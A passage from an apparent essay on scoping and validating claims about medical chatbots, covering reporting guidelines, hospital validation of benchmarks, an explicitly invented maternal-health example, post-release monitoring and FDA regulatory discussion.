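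| Guideline | What it asks authors to state about scope | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Intended use, intended users, target population and model version | How the researchers judged the output |
| CHART | Model, version, prompts and the dates on which researchers used the chatbot | What counted as a good answer |
| DECIDE-AI | Condition, patients, users, place in the care pathway and system version | Errors, ease of use and how far users agreed with the system |

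Under all three guidelines, researchers should identify the system they tested. The dates CHART requests are particularly useful because a company can change a chatbot without changing its name. DECIDE-AI covers the most beyond the text of the reply, because it includes what people did with the advice.

None of the three reporting guidelines requires researchers to measure patients' experience, partly because the guidelines cover only how a study is reported. A study can therefore follow CHART closely without asking patients anything.

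In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that people who build benchmarks specify the scope of what they measure and acknowledge any aspects they exclude. In a health care study, the acknowledgement could be one sentence stating that nobody asked patients about their care. Writing it would take almost no effort, and reviewers could then count how often evidence from patients is missing.

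### Hospitals as validators of benchmarks

Even a clearly described benchmark may not predict how a model performs at a particular hospital. Alaa and colleagues compared exam scores with performance on one medical centre's records, and they want hospitals to run such checks routinely without sharing their records. Each benchmark would come with explicit claims about what it measures. Hospitals would publish validation scores, and a leaderboard would use them to rank the benchmarks themselves. Developers could then choose benchmarks validated by hospitals like the ones they hope to serve.

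An alternative is to test models directly on hospital data. Alaa and colleagues reply that many hospitals are reluctant to share data, that most researchers can't embed a model in a health system, and that even tests built from real records involve design choices that need checking. This is a good answer for outside researchers, but a hospital about to buy a chatbot would probably learn more by testing that chatbot directly, with about the same amount of work.

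Alaa and colleagues don't estimate how much work this would take, but it could be considerable. If a hospital matches 200 exam questions to ten notes each, and a clinician spends three minutes checking each match, the checking takes 100 hours. The hospital also has to run many models, because a correlation based on only a few is very imprecise. With seven models, the correlation between exam scores and real performance has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With 20 models the figure is about 0.44, but the hospital then has 40,000 outputs to score, and each model must be approved to process patients' notes.

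It is unclear who would pay for validation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. If only large teaching hospitals can afford the work, the validation scores will mostly be based on their patients. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes another option FDA is considering, in which independent organisations maintain test data and carry out part of the assessment. This would spread the cost, but the data would be less local.

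The method also works only for what hospitals record. To check whether a rubric that scores replies for kindness and clarity predicts how patients feel, a hospital would have to survey the patients.

### Rewriting "expert level in maternal health"

Suppose a developer announces that "the model performs at expert level in maternal health". The evidence is a test of a chatbot for new mothers (all the details are invented). A scoped version of the claim might read:

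> In June 2026, version 2.3 of our chatbot replied in English to 400 messages from women who had given birth at two hospitals in northern England in the previous 12 weeks. A panel of doctors had judged that 100 of the messages described symptoms needing same-day care. The chatbot advised same-day care for 94 of these, and midwives from the same hospitals did so for 92. Of the other 300 messages, the chatbot advised same-day care unnecessarily for 30 and the midwives for 24. We did not measure whether women understood or followed the advice, whether their health improved, or whether they felt listened to. We have not tested other languages, longer conversations or later versions.

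"Expert" now means a midwife at one of two hospitals, whereas a reader of the original sentence might have imagined a senior obstetrician. "Maternal health" now means one task in the first 12 weeks after birth. Readers can also use the numbers to work out how precise the comparison is. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points worse than the midwives to 9 points better.

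Each part of the claim excludes uses that the original sentence seemed to cover:

| Part of the claim | A use it does not cover | Why the result might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A midwife who pastes in her notes | She has already picked out the relevant symptoms |
| Population | Women in late pregnancy | Some warning signs are different, such as a baby moving less |
| Language | Messages in Somali | The model may misunderstand how a woman describes a symptom |
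| Task | Advice about breastfeeding | Recognising an emergency requires different knowledge |
| Version | Version 2.4 | New hidden instructions may change the replies |

The scoped claim is too long for a headline, but it could be shortened to "Version 2.3 recognised urgent symptoms in English messages from new mothers about as often as midwives did. We don't know whether it makes women safer." This omits a lot, but it gives a hospital manager no reason to assume that the chatbot can write discharge letters.

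### When nobody can list all the uses

People use a general model in more ways than anyone could list, but a statement of scope doesn't need a complete list. A developer can state which uses it has tested, mark all others as untested, and monitor how people actually use the model.

The FDA's discussion paper takes a similar approach, modelled on the training and licensing of doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark test, including tests of communication, performance across different groups of patients, and whether a product stays within its scope. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure. The tests would apply to "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model alone. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the product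 alongside normal care without showing clinicians its output.

After release, a developer could read a random sample of conversations each month, sort them by use and compare the results with its list of tested uses. If many mothers ask about medicines and the developer hasn't tested that use, it should test or restrict it. A sample of 500 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including a use that accounts for 1 per cent of the total, but only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that accounts for one conversation in 5,000. Because this monitoring involves reading what women wrote about their bodies and moods, the developer needs their consent and must store the conversations carefully.

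The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of a product, and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the FDA has suggested this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

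Speakers at the November 2025 meeting were more sceptical. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with FDA's limited resources.

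The exchange makes more sense when mistakes are easy to see and correct. A midwife who checks a chatbot's draft of a letter can report that it is clumsy. But if the chatbot wrongly reassures a woman with pre-eclampsia, she may thank it and leave, and the developer may never learn that she became seriously ill. Finding such cases would require linking conversations to hospital records or contacting the women afterwards.

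### Problems that a clear scope does not solve

A developer may not know when its own product has changed, because many health care chatbots run on another company's model, which that company can update without warning. Innolitics suggests that developers repeat their tests every night to catch such changes. FDA has also raised the idea of a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially describe their models and commit to announcing updates, but it acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

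Labelling a use as untested may not change what people do, either. A new mother awake at three in the morning is unlikely to check which uses have been tested before she types. A chatbot tested only on questions about breastfeeding will still get messages about blurred vision. Refusing to answer could delay her care, and a confident answer would go beyond the evidence. The safest response is probably to tell her to seek urgent care, but the chatbot can do that only if it recognises the emergency. Any chatbot offered to new mothers therefore needs testing on urgent symptoms, whatever its stated purpose.
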